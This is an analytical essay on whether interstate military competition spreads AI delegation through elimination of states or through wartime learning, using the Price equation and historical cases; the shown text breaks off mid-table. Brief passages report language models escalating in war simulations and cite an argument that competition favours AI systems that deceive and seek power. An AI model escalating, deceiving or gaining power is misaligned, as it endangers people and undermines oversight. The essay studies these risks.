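# How military competition pushes states to delegate to AI: elimination and learning in war

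## Two ways a military practice can spread among states

Military delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a machine make a military decision that a person used to make, such as choosing a target or approving a strike. Some people who study war expect rivalry between states to take delegation further than most governments would like. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described this pressure in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that senior US officers generally want people to stay in control, but that an opponent whose machines decide faster could push them to delegate too, even if the faster decisions are worse.

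The argument is rather vague about how competition pushes states to delegate. One possible way is elimination, in which armed forces that keep people in charge might lose wars so badly that their states disappear, leaving only states that delegated. The usual starting point for this idea is the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's theory of international politics. Another is within-war learning, in which armed forces that are losing might notice, change how they fight during the war, and survive. Either way, someone who compared the world before and after would find more delegation.

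### Degrees of delegation

Delegation is a matter of degree. In terminal guidance, a modest form, a person picks a target, such as a particular vehicle, and software steers the weapon over the last stretch. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) sets out the US Department of Defense's definitions, which class a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

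Decision-support systems sift data and recommend targets, and a person approves or refuses each strike, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. Sari distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons because they inform a decision to use force but do not apply it. The person's approval may be a strong or weak check, depending on how much time they have and whether they can see anything the machine did not show them.

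A weapon that selects and strikes targets on its own takes over more of the operator's work. The US defines an autonomous weapon as any system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to defend against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980. It searches for targets, identifies threats, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. People still decide when to turn on the automated mode, and Scharre told Rodriguez that armed forces have not used such modes widely in combat.

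Telling whether a person or a machine chose a target is harder than it looks. A United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the GGE on LAWS, worked on this question from 2024 to 2026. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that people who pick out a particular enemy formation when planning an attack have determined the targets themselves, but if they name only a category of objects and the system works out which of them to attack, the weapon falls within the group's description. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states ended their November talks without settling whether any future rules would bind them.

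Sari argues that people help select targets even when a weapon is autonomous, because operators set the target profile that the weapon compares with its sensor data. Militaries select targets by gradually narrowing down candidates over many steps, and Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will carry out only some of those steps, mostly the later ones.

Advice on plans and strategy is hard to place on this scale. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps leading to a strike. It also reports simulations in which language models acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers. In one, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, all five models escalated. A state could rely heavily on such advice and still require a person to approve every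 shot, even though the advice concerns much bigger decisions than whether to shoot at one truck. A figure for how much a state delegates is therefore of little use unless we know which decisions it covers.

### Whether states changed or disappeared

Suppose ten states of equal size each let machines make some share of one class of decisions, such as whether to fire on a particular vehicle. Two states delegate 60% of these decisions and the other eight delegate 10%, so the average is 20%. If delegating brings an advantage in war, the eight are laggards, meaning states that have not adopted a method their rivals use to advantage.

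If other states absorb four of the laggards and every survivor goes on as before, two states at 60% and four at 10% are left. The average over the six is 26.7%, though no armed force has learned anything. If there are no conquests and four laggards instead raise their share to 40% during a war, two states stand at 60%, four at 40% and four at 10%, and the average over the ten is 32%. The numbers are invented, so the difference between 26.7% and 32% is not meaningful. The useful test is whether the average moved because some states dropped out of it or because the states still in it changed their shares.

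Evolutionary biologists have a general form of this test, the Price equation, which George Price derived around 1970 and intended for selection of every kind, genetic or not. In words, the change in the average of a trait has two parts. One is the covariance of survival or growth with the trait, which is positive when the members that have more of the trait also tend to last longer or get bigger. The other is the average change within the survivors, with more weight on those that grew. In symbols close to those of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*:

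Change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a state's level of delegation and Δz is the change in that level. Biologists call w fitness, and here it is the state's share of the whole afterwards divided by its share before. E is an average over the original states. When four of ten equal states vanish, each survivor's share goes from a tenth to a sixth, so w is 1.67 for the six survivors and 0 for the other four. The covariance is then 6.7 percentage points and the other term is zero. When no state vanishes, w is 1 for every state, the covariance is zero, and all 12 points come from change within states.

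Real history would mix the two, and the same arithmetic separates them.

| What happens to the ten states | New average | Points from states disappearing | Points from survivors changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four laggards vanish, nobody changes | 26.7% | +6.7 | 0 |
| Nobody vanishes, four laggards rise to 40% | 32% | 0 | +12 |
| Two laggards vanish, two others rise to 40% | 30% | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| Both heavy delegators vanish, the other eight rise to 35% | 35% | −10 | +25 |

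In the last row, both pioneers lose their independence, so elimination works against delegation, yet delegation still rises. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, found the same effect in simulated populations of 1,000 singers whose songs grew simpler over 20 generations. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random and simplified what they misremembered. In the third, they preferred the most elaborate singers but forgot so much that songs still grew simpler. The three curves looked almost identical. Likewise, the spread of drones that choose their own targets would not by itself show that states without them had been eliminated.

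Elimination can raise average delegation only if states already differ in how much they delegate. If all ten states delegated 10%, conquerors could remove nine of them and the average would stay at 10%. In the example as given, elimination alone could not lift the average above 60%, the level of the states that delegate most. Some state has to begin delegating, or delegate more, for another reason.

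Critics have called the equation a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is a tautology but doesn't consider this a flaw. He argues that the equation is exact because it only rewrites the total change, and that rewriting can reveal relations that were hard to see before. That seems right here, where the purpose is sorting. But the equation alone can't forecast anything, since the covariance may differ from one decade to the next. A positive covariance also doesn't establish that delegation helped any state survive, because rich states might buy more AI and also survive more often because they are rich.

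The split also depends on what counts as one member of the population. Gardner allows members to be weighted by size, which matters if conquerors grow. Suppose the two heavy delegators each conquer two laggards and run the new territory in their own way. The average across surviving states is still 26.7%. Weighted by territory, the average is 40%, because the conquerors now hold six tenths of the world. That is a rise of 20 points, all of it in the covariance. If the members are instead pieces of territory, the same conquest eliminates none of them and moves four from 10% to 60%, so the whole 20 points is change within survivors.

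Small societies show why it matters whether we count groups or people. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites an estimate that 10% of clans among New Guinea horticulturalists died out every 25 years. It also notes that a group that loses a war may cease to exist while its surviving members quickly join the winners. A count of clans would record this as an extinction, even though many of the people survived as converts. Since the question here is what rivalry does to states, it makes sense to track states.

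### Occupation, lost territory and new regimes

Tracking states over time requires a definition of state death. A state dies when it loses control of its own foreign policy to another state through conquest, occupation or merger, though some cases don't fit this definition well.

Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition restored its independence in February 1991. Kuwait therefore counts as eliminated if 1989 is compared with the autumn of 1990, but as a survivor if 1989 is compared with 1992, in which case any change in its army counts as learning. Both descriptions are correct, so a count has to fix its dates, and it does better to record the elimination and the restoration separately. A government that can expect rescue also faces a weaker threat than one that cannot.

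A state that loses territory in a defeat is partly eliminated. Prussia lost roughly half its land after Napoleon beat it, but it remained a state and later rebuilt its army. Counting states equally would record Prussia only as a survivor, but weighting them by size puts its w well below 1, and the covariance reflects the loss. The army reforms count as change within survivors, though they were not strictly within-war learning, because most of them came after the peace of 1807.

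A state survives a change of regime if its own people bring it about, as Iranians did in 1979, and any changes the new rulers make to the army again count as change within a surviving state. If a foreign power installs the rulers and directs their foreign policy, the state has died by the rule above, even if its flag and borders stay the same.

### Copying without a war

States can also copy each other's military methods without being at war, either because they fear defeat or because they want standing. This peacetime imitation belongs to the same term of the Price equation as within-war learning, since in both cases surviving states change. The difference is whether the state is at war when it changes. More than twenty other states adopted the Phalanx after the US Navy did, and a state doesn't need to be at war to buy such a system. P2P Foundation's *Cultural Multilevel Selection*, a wiki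 page that draws on the work of Peter Turchin, calls elimination the most powerful way for useful traits to spread among polities but selective imitation "equally important, and perhaps more common in action". Its main example is the spread of firearms, cannon, tactics and drill in early modern Europe.

Much of the writing on cultural evolution counts imitation as a form of selection, which can mislead readers who take "selection" to mean elimination. Nettle, for example, measures a singer's fitness by the number of people who learn from that singer. By that measure, a laggard that rises from 10% to 40% by copying has inherited six tenths of its practice from the states at 60% and four tenths from its own past. The 12 points in the table's second row then move into the covariance, even though no state has been eliminated. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* distinguishes conquest,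 a process that acts on whole groups, from copying, a decision that individuals make.

A state can copy a rival's practice only if it can see what to copy. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts the radio antennas on a rival crew's boats, which neighbours might imitate, with a good bookkeeping system, which might spread only because crews without one tend to fail. Military software is more like the bookkeeping system because it is hard for outsiders to observe. Scharre pointed out to Rodriguez that a government can count another state's aircraft and tanks but has great difficulty telling whose swarming algorithm is better.

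How a practice spreads affects how soon states delegate to AI. Elimination can spread a practice no faster than the states that lag behind lose their independence. Learning within a war can happen without any state being destroyed, as long as the war lasts long enough for an armed force to work out what is going wrong and respond. Imitation can start as soon as one government believes that another has an advantage. That may be well before anyone knows whether the advantage is real because, as Scharre told Rodriguez, militaries never really know what will work until they fight.

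## The case for elimination

The case for elimination begins with an argument about firms. Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profit, although managers don't know enough to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economics could do without this assumption. When the future is uncertain, each choice has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap, so no one can follow a rule like "choose the most profitable action". But whatever their managers are thinking, only firms that make money stay open. A firm can survive by doing better than its actual competitors, even if it hasn't found the best method.

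Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon, everyone still moving is on that road. An observer might think they had planned well, though they were only lucky. If the petrol supply moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

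Another of his examples is closer to military delegation. Wages rise, and every employer says truthfully that this hasn't changed how many people they employ. Firms that already used more machinery per worker now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so average machinery per worker rises among the surviving firms. Similarly, generals could truthfully say that they have no plans to let machines choose targets, and average delegation would still rise if the states that already delegate more tend to outlast the others. In the Price equation, all of that change would appear in the covariance term.

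The idea came partly from the study of war. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's early thinking, traces his interest in uncertainty to his work on military systems at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute.

Alchian used blind chance only as a starting point, then added imitation and trial and error. He also warned against treating survival as proof of merit. Borrowing from the mathematician Émile Borel, he imagined two million Parisians pairing off to toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a state may have lasted for centuries through luck, with little help from its military methods.

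### States that fall by the wayside

Waltz applied this reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He didn't cite Alchian there, but Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, considers the influence unmistakable. Waltz compared states to firms that blunder along while the market sorts the well-run from the rest. States that follow successful practices rise to the top more often, he wrote, and the others "fall by the wayside". He also allowed for imitation, but the elimination argument depends only on the sorting. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, stresses that Waltz repeatedly refused to assume that states are rational, because he saw too much foolish behaviour in history.

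The argument is attractive because it doesn't require any government to know that delegation works. Some governments only have to try it, perhaps because they are short of recruits or because a contractor lobbied well, and then keep it long enough for its effects to show in a war. The argument therefore suits AI, whose effects Dafoe (2022) expects to be hard to foresee, in the military as elsewhere.

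Mearsheimer thinks Waltz seriously weakened his theory by dropping the assumption that states are rational. He argues that a theory that can't predict what great powers will do is unlikely to predict the outcomes they produce. Alchian's wage example suggests that this isn't always so, since the average can be predictable even when no single firm is. But Alchian imagined thousands of travellers, enough for somebody to pick the right road, and the world has only a handful of great powers. Quite possibly none of them tries the best arrangement, or the one that does loses its war for some other reason.

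### War and the European state

The best-known historical case comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that war built the European state. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, sets out the history behind the argument. From the early fourteenth century, massed foot soldiers and English longbowmen began to beat heavy cavalry. A foot soldier was much cheaper to equip than a knight, who by some calculations required the labour of roughly 500 commoners, but victory took so many foot soldiers that war as a whole cost more. Siege guns then forced rulers to build more expensive fortresses. Rulers who could tax and administer on a large scale could pay for these armies and fortresses, and their victories let them take more land, which raised the standard that other rulers had to meet. Tilly compared the process to a protection racket in which kings displaced lesser lords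 because they supplied protection more efficiently.

In the late medieval world, the territorial state had several rivals, including would-be universal empires, city-states, leagues of trading cities and loose federations like the Swiss one. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over these rivals because of their institutions. For example, they standardised weights and measures, and this kind of economic order was associated with a greater capacity to wage war.

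It is unclear how much of the later convergence came from destruction. Spruyt asks separately where new forms of rule came from and why one of them prevailed. On the second question, he doubts "strong-form selection", in which a harsh environment leaves a single surviving type. He points out that this is rare even in biology, and that odd political forms often persist in niches. Rulers also chose better arrangements deliberately, partly because their subjects could leave, and new polities modelled themselves on existing ones. The European record therefore supports the claim that war put some forms of rule at a disadvantage, but it doesn't separate the effect of elimination from the effects of deliberate choice and imitation.

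One standard objection to Tilly helps the elimination argument. Historians following Joseph Strayer found effective royal administration in Norman lands and in France by the thirteenth century, before the great changes in military technology. This timing is a problem for the view that war caused the administrative innovation, but it fits elimination, which requires better-run states to exist already when the wars begin.

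The more recent *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* questions Tilly's link between foreign competition and heavier taxation, because rivals at home already push leaders to extract as much as they can. In its model, competition produces larger but more decentralised empires in low-density systems, while in high-density systems it produces larger and more centralised states, provided that independence is valuable. If competition can favour either centralisation or decentralisation, it may also favour different levels of delegation to AI in different state systems.

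The mass army is a weaker case for elimination than it first appears, because states could copy it from one another. Barry Posen, a political scientist, studied its spread after the French Revolution, when nationalism helped states raise and motivate very large forces. Rendall notes that nationalism enabled Napoleonic France to conquer half of Europe. But Germany then copied French nationalism and eclipsed France, so the practice continued after French dominance ended. Posen's general view, as Mearsheimer summarises it, is that states act strategically when others seriously threaten them and let the bad habits of their military organisations take over when they feel safe. This theory explains how states change under threat without requiring any of them to be eliminated.

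### What the chain requires

The argument is that states differ in how they fight, and when they go to war, the laggards lose and the winners absorb them, growing larger and running the new territory in their own way.

Rendall points out that selection can't occur unless traits are reasonably stable, and suggests that institutions, material resources and long-held beliefs about strategy do for states what genes do for animals. Delegation may not be stable enough. A government can issue an order changing the rule that a person must approve each strike, perhaps during a war in which the rule would have put it at a disadvantage. The things delegation depends on, such as a supply of suitable weapons and officers who trust them, change more slowly and are better candidates for selection.

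For elimination to spread a military practice, states that are slow to adopt it must also lose for that reason. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany overran in the Second World War. Geography seems a more likely explanation. When location or size decides most wars, a useful military practice can have little effect on which states survive.

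After the victory, the winner has to take over the loser and replace its methods. A winner that takes only a province, or leaves the local army alone, hardly changes the mix of methods among states. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state has a 20% chance of fighting a major war in a given decade, and that a laggard loses 60% of its wars while a heavy delegator loses 40%. If one defeat in ten ends in absorption, 1.2% of laggards and 0.8% of delegators are eliminated per decade. The gap is only 0.4 percentage points, despite delegation's large advantage in war. If eight defeats in ten end in absorption, the gap is 3.2 points.

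The last requirement, that winners grow, clashes with the rest of Waltz's theory. He held that when one state gains too much power, others combine against it and its success leads to failure. If he was right, resistance is strongest when elimination is working best, because a state that had conquered several laggards would face a coalition of everyone left, including states that delegate very little. The elimination argument therefore holds only if such coalitions form late or the advantage from delegation is big enough to beat them.

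### Growth without deaths

The obvious objection is that few states die, especially since 1945. Rendall adds that even in earlier centuries Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition and survived, while stronger states collapsed. The economist Edith Penrose made a similar objection about firms in 1952. She argued that nothing guarantees that more new firms will appear than can survive, so competition may not be fierce enough to leave only the best adapted.

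Waltz replied that large firms in a concentrated market seldom go bankrupt either, but their fortunes still rise and fall. Rendall thinks this is a good reply and rebuilds the theory around it. A few great powers shape international politics more than the many small states do, just as giants like Walmart define a market in which corner shops outnumber them. He therefore measures a state's fitness by its expected influence over international relations. On this view, states can survive easily but struggle to become great powers and remain so.

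Growth can raise average delegation just as elimination does, even if every state survives. In the earlier example of ten invented states, two delegate at 60% and eight at 10%. If the two heavy delegators grow until they hold half the world's military power between them, and no state changes how much it delegates, the average across states stays at 20%. The average weighted by power rises to 35%, and the covariance accounts for the whole rise.

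In its best form, the case for elimination implies that a practice can become common among the most influential states even though it makes each of them less safe. Rendall compares Sweden, which left the great-power game and had three fairly quiet centuries, with Prussia, which rose to great influence but, as Germany, twice failed to dominate Europe and was partitioned. Sweden was safer, but Prussia did more to shape Europe. If delegating to machines raised both the chance of dominance and the chance of disaster, the leading states could well be those that had delegated and had not yet met with disaster.

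The repair is less decisive than it looks, though, because the practice still has to be what makes a state grow. Rendall lists coal and steel among the sources of influence, and if a state grew because of its coal, its other habits would gain influence too, whether or not they helped. Influence can also be short-lived. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise in the 1930s and then led to their encirclement and defeat, so whether it counts as a successful trait depends on when we look.

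Rendall's measure of fitness also counts copying, as Nettle's did for singers. Rendall says states spread their traits far more often through imitators than through offspring such as colonies. He finds only one clear case of a great power's offspring becoming a great power itself, the United States. So only the part of his argument about unequal growth supports elimination.

Selection inside states can also work against selection between them. European monarchs knew that nationalism strengthened armies but feared it as a threat to their thrones, and politicians who promoted it lost their positions. Nationalism stayed rare until late in the nineteenth century, when governments found ways to use it. An army that would fight better by delegating to AI could likewise hold back for decades if officers who proposed delegation were denied promotion. Holding back may not even hurt a rich state much.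 Rendall argues that the Western democracies competed less hard than the Soviet Union during the Cold War but made up for it with their larger economies.

### A model of conquest

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their simplest version, two societies divide a fixed number of units of land. Each produces a certain amount of military strength, which they call state power, per unit of land. In each period, at most one unit changes hands. The chance that society 1 loses a unit depends on its force ratio:

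Force ratio of society 1 = (A + L₁s₁) / (A + L₂s₂)

L is the land a society holds, s is its state power per unit of land, and A is the strength of geographically protected outsiders who trouble both societies equally. Below some threshold, the society loses a unit of land with a fixed probability p. Above it, the probability shrinks to p times ε raised to the power of the excess, where ε is a small number. A society that holds all the land is therefore hard to dislodge, but it can still lose land. Once a challenger has a foothold, each society is equally likely to gain land from the other until one of them holds all of it again.

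In a numerical example, ten units of land are divided between a strong society with s = 2 and a weak one with s = 1, with a threshold of 10 and an ε of 0.5. In the long run, the process must leave each division of the land as often as it returns to it, and this balance determines the share of time it spends in each.

| Strength of outsiders (A) | Strong society holds everything | Weak society holds everything | Land divided |
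|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 75% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% |

With weak outsiders, the society with more state power rules alone nearly all the time. With outsiders three times as strong, its advantage disappears, and all eleven ways of dividing the land are equally common. Levine and Modica prove that the general pattern holds for many societies and a wide range of rules. As long as the outsiders stay below a critical strength, only the societies with the most state power hold all the land for any appreciable share of time as ε shrinks towards zero.

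They compare this with the historical record. By their count, a single state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, Egypt for 87% of the 1,617 years to 1069 BCE, and Persia for 84% of the 1,201 years to 651 CE. The big exceptions are India, and Europe after Rome. Levine and Modica attribute both to outsiders protected by geography. England and Scandinavia were protected by water and had about 8% and 5% of continental Europe's population. India's invaders came from Central Asia, which was protected by mountains and desert and had about 5% of India's population. Mongolia, by contrast, had less than half a percent of China's.

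These figures fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Levine and Modica picked out the outsiders after the fact, and they admit that England and Scandinavia had interests on the continent at various times. Long rule by one state also doesn't show that the state won because of its institutions. The model leaves out laggards that copy the winner, because a society in the simple version keeps its level of state power until it has no land left. In the general version, a society can lose a unit of land to a breakaway group trying new institutions as well as to a conqueror.

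In Levine and Modica's model, conflict rewards state power. They show that the institutions producing the most state power tend to have higher taxes and leave ordinary producers worse off than the institutions that would maximise welfare. They discuss technology only in passing, but say that if institutions are the same and outsiders are weak, the state with the better technology should end up ruling alone. Delegation to AI could spread this way even if nearly everyone would have preferred a world without it. Once one state ruled alone, it would have little military reason to delegate further.

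### The argument applied to AI

Writers on AI often borrow the language of selection, but they usually describe states acting on foresight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states with no authority above them put their own strength first for security, since help from others is uncertain, and that they may race on AI because it could transform economic and military power. Governments that see a danger and act on it could all delegate more before anyone fights. They resemble the rational states that Waltz declined to assume more than Alchian's lucky travellers.

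Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes an openly Darwinian argument that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI systems that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. Selection in this argument acts mainly on AI systems. A defence ministry could replace a cautious targeting system with a more aggressive one, and the state would survive with a changed practice, so the argument can be right even if no state is conquered.

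*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, discusses how AI could weaken citizens' influence over their states. People have some influence because states have needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and AI could make them less necessary. Competition between states gives governments a reason to let this happen. Fear of falling behind would be enough to make them do so, though the destruction of states that refused would push in the same direction.

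*Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in International Studies Quarterly (2024) on technology and the internal structure of states, uses the term "competitive pressure" in its subtitle. The term fits both a state that its rivals destroy and a state that reorganises because it fears them. The difference matters greatly for policy. A government that delegates to AI out of fear might stop if its rivals agreed to stop too, or if it learned that their systems worked badly. Under pure elimination, persuading one government to hold back would only make that government likely to lose.

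A purely eliminative argument about AI would most resemble Levine and Modica's remark on technology. It would hold only if delegation won wars, laggards couldn't buy or copy it, and winners took over the losers despite the coalitions Waltz expected. Conquest would also have to finish before the laggards decided to delegate too.

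## The case for learning within wars

During a war, an army can change how it fights many times before its state could be eliminated. The ten invented states from earlier, two heavy delegators and eight laggards, show how much this could matter. Under the invented odds in which one defeat in ten ends in absorption, elimination raises average delegation, counting states equally, by about 0.03 percentage points in a decade. If instead the one in five laggards that go to war each decade all learn to delegate 40%, the average rises by 4.8 points.

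Elimination has a larger effect if we weight states by territory and assume that a heavy delegator takes over every conquered laggard, but it still adds only about half a point. Learning would add as much if just one in ten of the laggards at war learned.

The comparison assumes that some armies learn during war, which is difficult. Williamson Murray's *Military Adaptation in War* (2009), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, starts from the historian Michael Howard's remark that armed forces inevitably get the next war wrong, mostly for reasons they can't control. It therefore matters how quickly they recognise the war they are actually in and adjust to it. The 2011 book version contrasts this with peacetime reform, when reformers have time to think but no enemy is trying to kill them. Armies at war have little time, but they can use the results of combat to work out what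 to change, if they interpret those results correctly.

According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, Theo Farrell, who studied British brigades in Helmand, argued in *Improving in War* (2010) that war pressures armed forces to improve, and occasionally rethink, their methods and equipment, because those that don't may lose. Michael Hunzeker's *Dying to Learn* (2021) explicitly assumes that some ways of fighting are better than others at any point in a war, even if this becomes clear only in hindsight, and that armed forces want to win while losing as few lives and as little equipment as possible. Waltz didn't need the second assumption, because elimination works on armies whatever they want, but learning requires people who notice that something is wrong and care enough to fix it.

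### The cycle and where it breaks

Learning in war runs in a cycle. Losses reveal a problem, units try remedies, someone judges which ones work, and commanders spread those through the force. The enemy then responds, which causes new losses.

Hunzeker and Harkness write in *Detecting the Need for Change* that researchers have tended to take for granted that armies notice when they need to change. Soldiers at the front are the first to feel a failure, but they are badly placed to work out its cause and are trained in fighting rather than analysis. Senior commanders, meanwhile, have too much information. A single US effort to measure the war in Vietnam produced 90,000 pages of data a month. Hunzeker and Harkness think an army needs a permanent system for filtering reports before they reach senior commanders, and that this system should include front-line soldiers as well as specialists and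 protect people who disagree.

Good reports don't help much if leaders won't act on them. Murray finds that most military leaders try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting, and change only after great losses. Discipline is part of the problem, because obedience holds units together in battle, but adapting requires subordinates who will question what their superiors believe. Murray writes that American officers of every rank were asking the right questions about Vietnam between 1964 and 1968, but nothing changed because President Johnson, Defense Secretary McNamara and General Westmoreland were not asking them.

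Once an army has noticed a problem, it needs a remedy it can use. In Hunzeker and Harkness's summary of Farrell's theory, adaptation is most likely to succeed when an army faces possible defeat, controls its units loosely and changes its leaders often. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Farrell also points out that forces can sometimes improve with only minor changes, or by applying their existing routines more thoroughly. Soldiers sometimes know of a remedy but can't use it because it costs too much or their government rules it out for political reasons.

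Remedies are hard to judge in battle because a unit that wins with a new method may owe its success to the method, the weather or a tired enemy. An army that copies its most successful unit could easily be copying luck, like someone trying to learn technique from Alchian's last hundred pairs of coin-tossers. Hunzeker's answer is a group of trained analysts who have access to the highest commanders and are free to tell them things they don't want to hear.

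A remedy that works still has to spread. In an interview with Dmitry Filipoff, also titled *Dying to Learn*, Hunzeker compared training scattered across many schools and units to making a photocopy of a photocopy. Each instructor passes on a slightly worse version, and some keep teaching the old method because they prefer it. Organisation also affected the spread of designs for gun trucks, cargo trucks that soldiers armed and armoured to protect convoys. Hunzeker and Harkness report Nina Kollars's finding that the US Army in Vietnam lost or duplicated most of its soldiers' experiments with these trucks because knowledge was dispersed. In Iraq, the army happened to group the technicians in two places, and good designs spread. Equipment that soldiers can't build themselves depends on officials at home. *Adaptation Under Fire*, a Diplomatic Courier review of a book on change in wartime, quotes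 the book's complaint about the Pentagon that "the commanders were at war, but the acquisition programs were not."

The enemy also learns, as the French army found in 1917 when it attacked with new offensive methods and met an equally new German defence. An army that learns too slowly may perfect its answer to a problem that the enemy has already replaced. Armies can learn faster with practice, and SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) finds that both sides in Ukraine have done so. When both sides learn at the same rate, each may change a great deal without gaining any advantage. Average delegation to AI could rise in this way without making either side safer.

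No single level of control suits all these steps. Loose control helps units find remedies but also lets them ignore those found by others. Remedies spread quickly under tight control, but it discourages the arguments that would test them. Hunzeker theorizes that armies learn fastest when they give junior commanders moderate freedom in battle, control training tightly from the centre and keep their analysts independent. Armies that learn this way may still lose. Hunzeker told Filipoff that the German army seemed to learn fastest on the Western Front, yet Germany lost the First World War.

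Almost every army has some unit trying something new, so learning is easy to find. Hunzeker and Harkness therefore count an army as having adapted only if the highest command responsible for winning the war changes what it does. Their rule suits a study of delegation by states, because one platoon that lets its drones choose targets barely changes a state's average level of delegation.

### Selection inside a state at war

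Some wartime change requires little learning in the ordinary sense. The enemy destroys units that fight badly, governments dismiss commanders who lose, and officials drop weapon designs that perform poorly.

An army might have four equal brigades, one of which delegates 60% of its decisions to machines while the other three delegate 10% each. The army's average is then 22.5%. If the enemy destroys two of the brigades that delegate 10%, the average of the remaining two is 35%, although neither has changed. If the army then raises two new brigades that copy the one delegating 60%, its average rises to 47.5%.

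If we apply the Price equation to brigades, the first of these rises is elimination, because all 12.5 points fall in the covariance term. If we apply it to states, the same 12.5 points are a change in one surviving state's level of delegation. Both descriptions are accurate, so we need a rule for classifying the rise. We count it as within-war learning because the state survives. It still has a government, taxpayers and recruits, and it can decide what sort of brigades to build next, which a conquered state can't do.

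The rule is "learning" only in a loose sense, since nobody in the army has to understand why the surviving brigade survived. Alchian's reasoning about firms fits brigades better than great powers. A large army has many units, they fight often, and it can replace them within months, so some unit is more likely to hit on a good method by chance, and battle is more likely to separate good methods from bad ones. Someone could find blind selection a plausible account of military change and still doubt that it works mainly by destroying states.

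States also make mistakes when they deliberately choose which generals and designs to keep. Generals can lose their jobs over an unlucky battle, and good designs can fail for lack of a sponsor. The P-51, one of the best fighter aircraft of the Second World War, combined an American airframe with a British engine. Murray notes that it was nearly overlooked in 1942 and 1943 because no part of the military bureaucracy was clearly responsible for it.

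### Hoffman's tournament

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman presents a mathematical model in which war improves military technology and every competitor survives. He describes the rulers of early modern Europe, who fought one another repeatedly with gunpowder weapons, as players in a tournament.

Two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P. Going to war has a fixed cost b, for setting up an army, a navy or a tax system. Each ruler i then chooses an amount of resources zᵢ to spend, at a political cost of cᵢ per unit. A ruler's chance of winning is that ruler's share of the total spending, so:

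Expected gain of ruler i = P × zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂) − cᵢzᵢ − b

Call the ruler with the lower political cost ruler 1, and write C for c₁ + c₂. If each ruler chooses the best response to the other, the results are:

Spending by ruler i: zᵢ = (P / C) × (1 − cᵢ / C)

Total spending: Z = P / C

Chance that ruler i wins: 1 − cᵢ / C

Before paying the fixed cost, ruler 2 expects to gain P × (c₁ / C)². Ruler 2 will fight only if this is at least b, which gives the condition for war:

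P ≥ b × (1 + c₂ / c₁)²

War is therefore likely when the prize is large, the fixed cost is small and the two rulers face similar political costs in raising resources. If one ruler can raise them at far lower political cost, the other stays out and there is no fighting. The same happens if one country is much bigger, as Hoffman says was roughly the case with China and Japan after the 1590s.

Improvement comes from learning by doing. Each unit of spending gives a ruler one random chance at an innovation, with a value somewhere between zero and a limit a set by the knowledge of the time. If all values in that range are equally likely, the best of Z attempts lies on average Z / (Z + 1) of the way up:

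Expected best innovation = aZ / (Z + 1) = aP / (P + C)

An innovation of 30% makes resources worth 30% more in the next round than they were at the start. The rulers' successors play that round and inherit the improvement. In the model, rulers at peace spend nothing on war, so no innovation occurs.

Suppose the prize is 9, the fixed cost is 0.5, the political costs for rulers 1 and 2 are 1 and 2, and the limit on innovation is 40%. The rulers fight because the prize exceeds the 4.5 needed for war. Ruler 1 spends 2 units and wins two times in three, while ruler 2 spends 1 unit. Each unit is one attempt at innovation, and the expected best of the three attempts is 30%. If ruler 2's political cost were 5, war would require a prize of at least 18, so ruler 1 would take the prize unopposed and neither side would learn anything.

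How much the weaker side gains depends on how easily knowledge passes between rivals. Hoffman measures that ease with a number f between 0 and 1. Ruler 1's successor draws on z₁ + fz₂ attempts, and ruler 2's successor draws on z₂ + fz₁.

| Ease of learning from the rival (f) | Expected innovation, ruler 1's successor | Expected innovation, ruler 2's successor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
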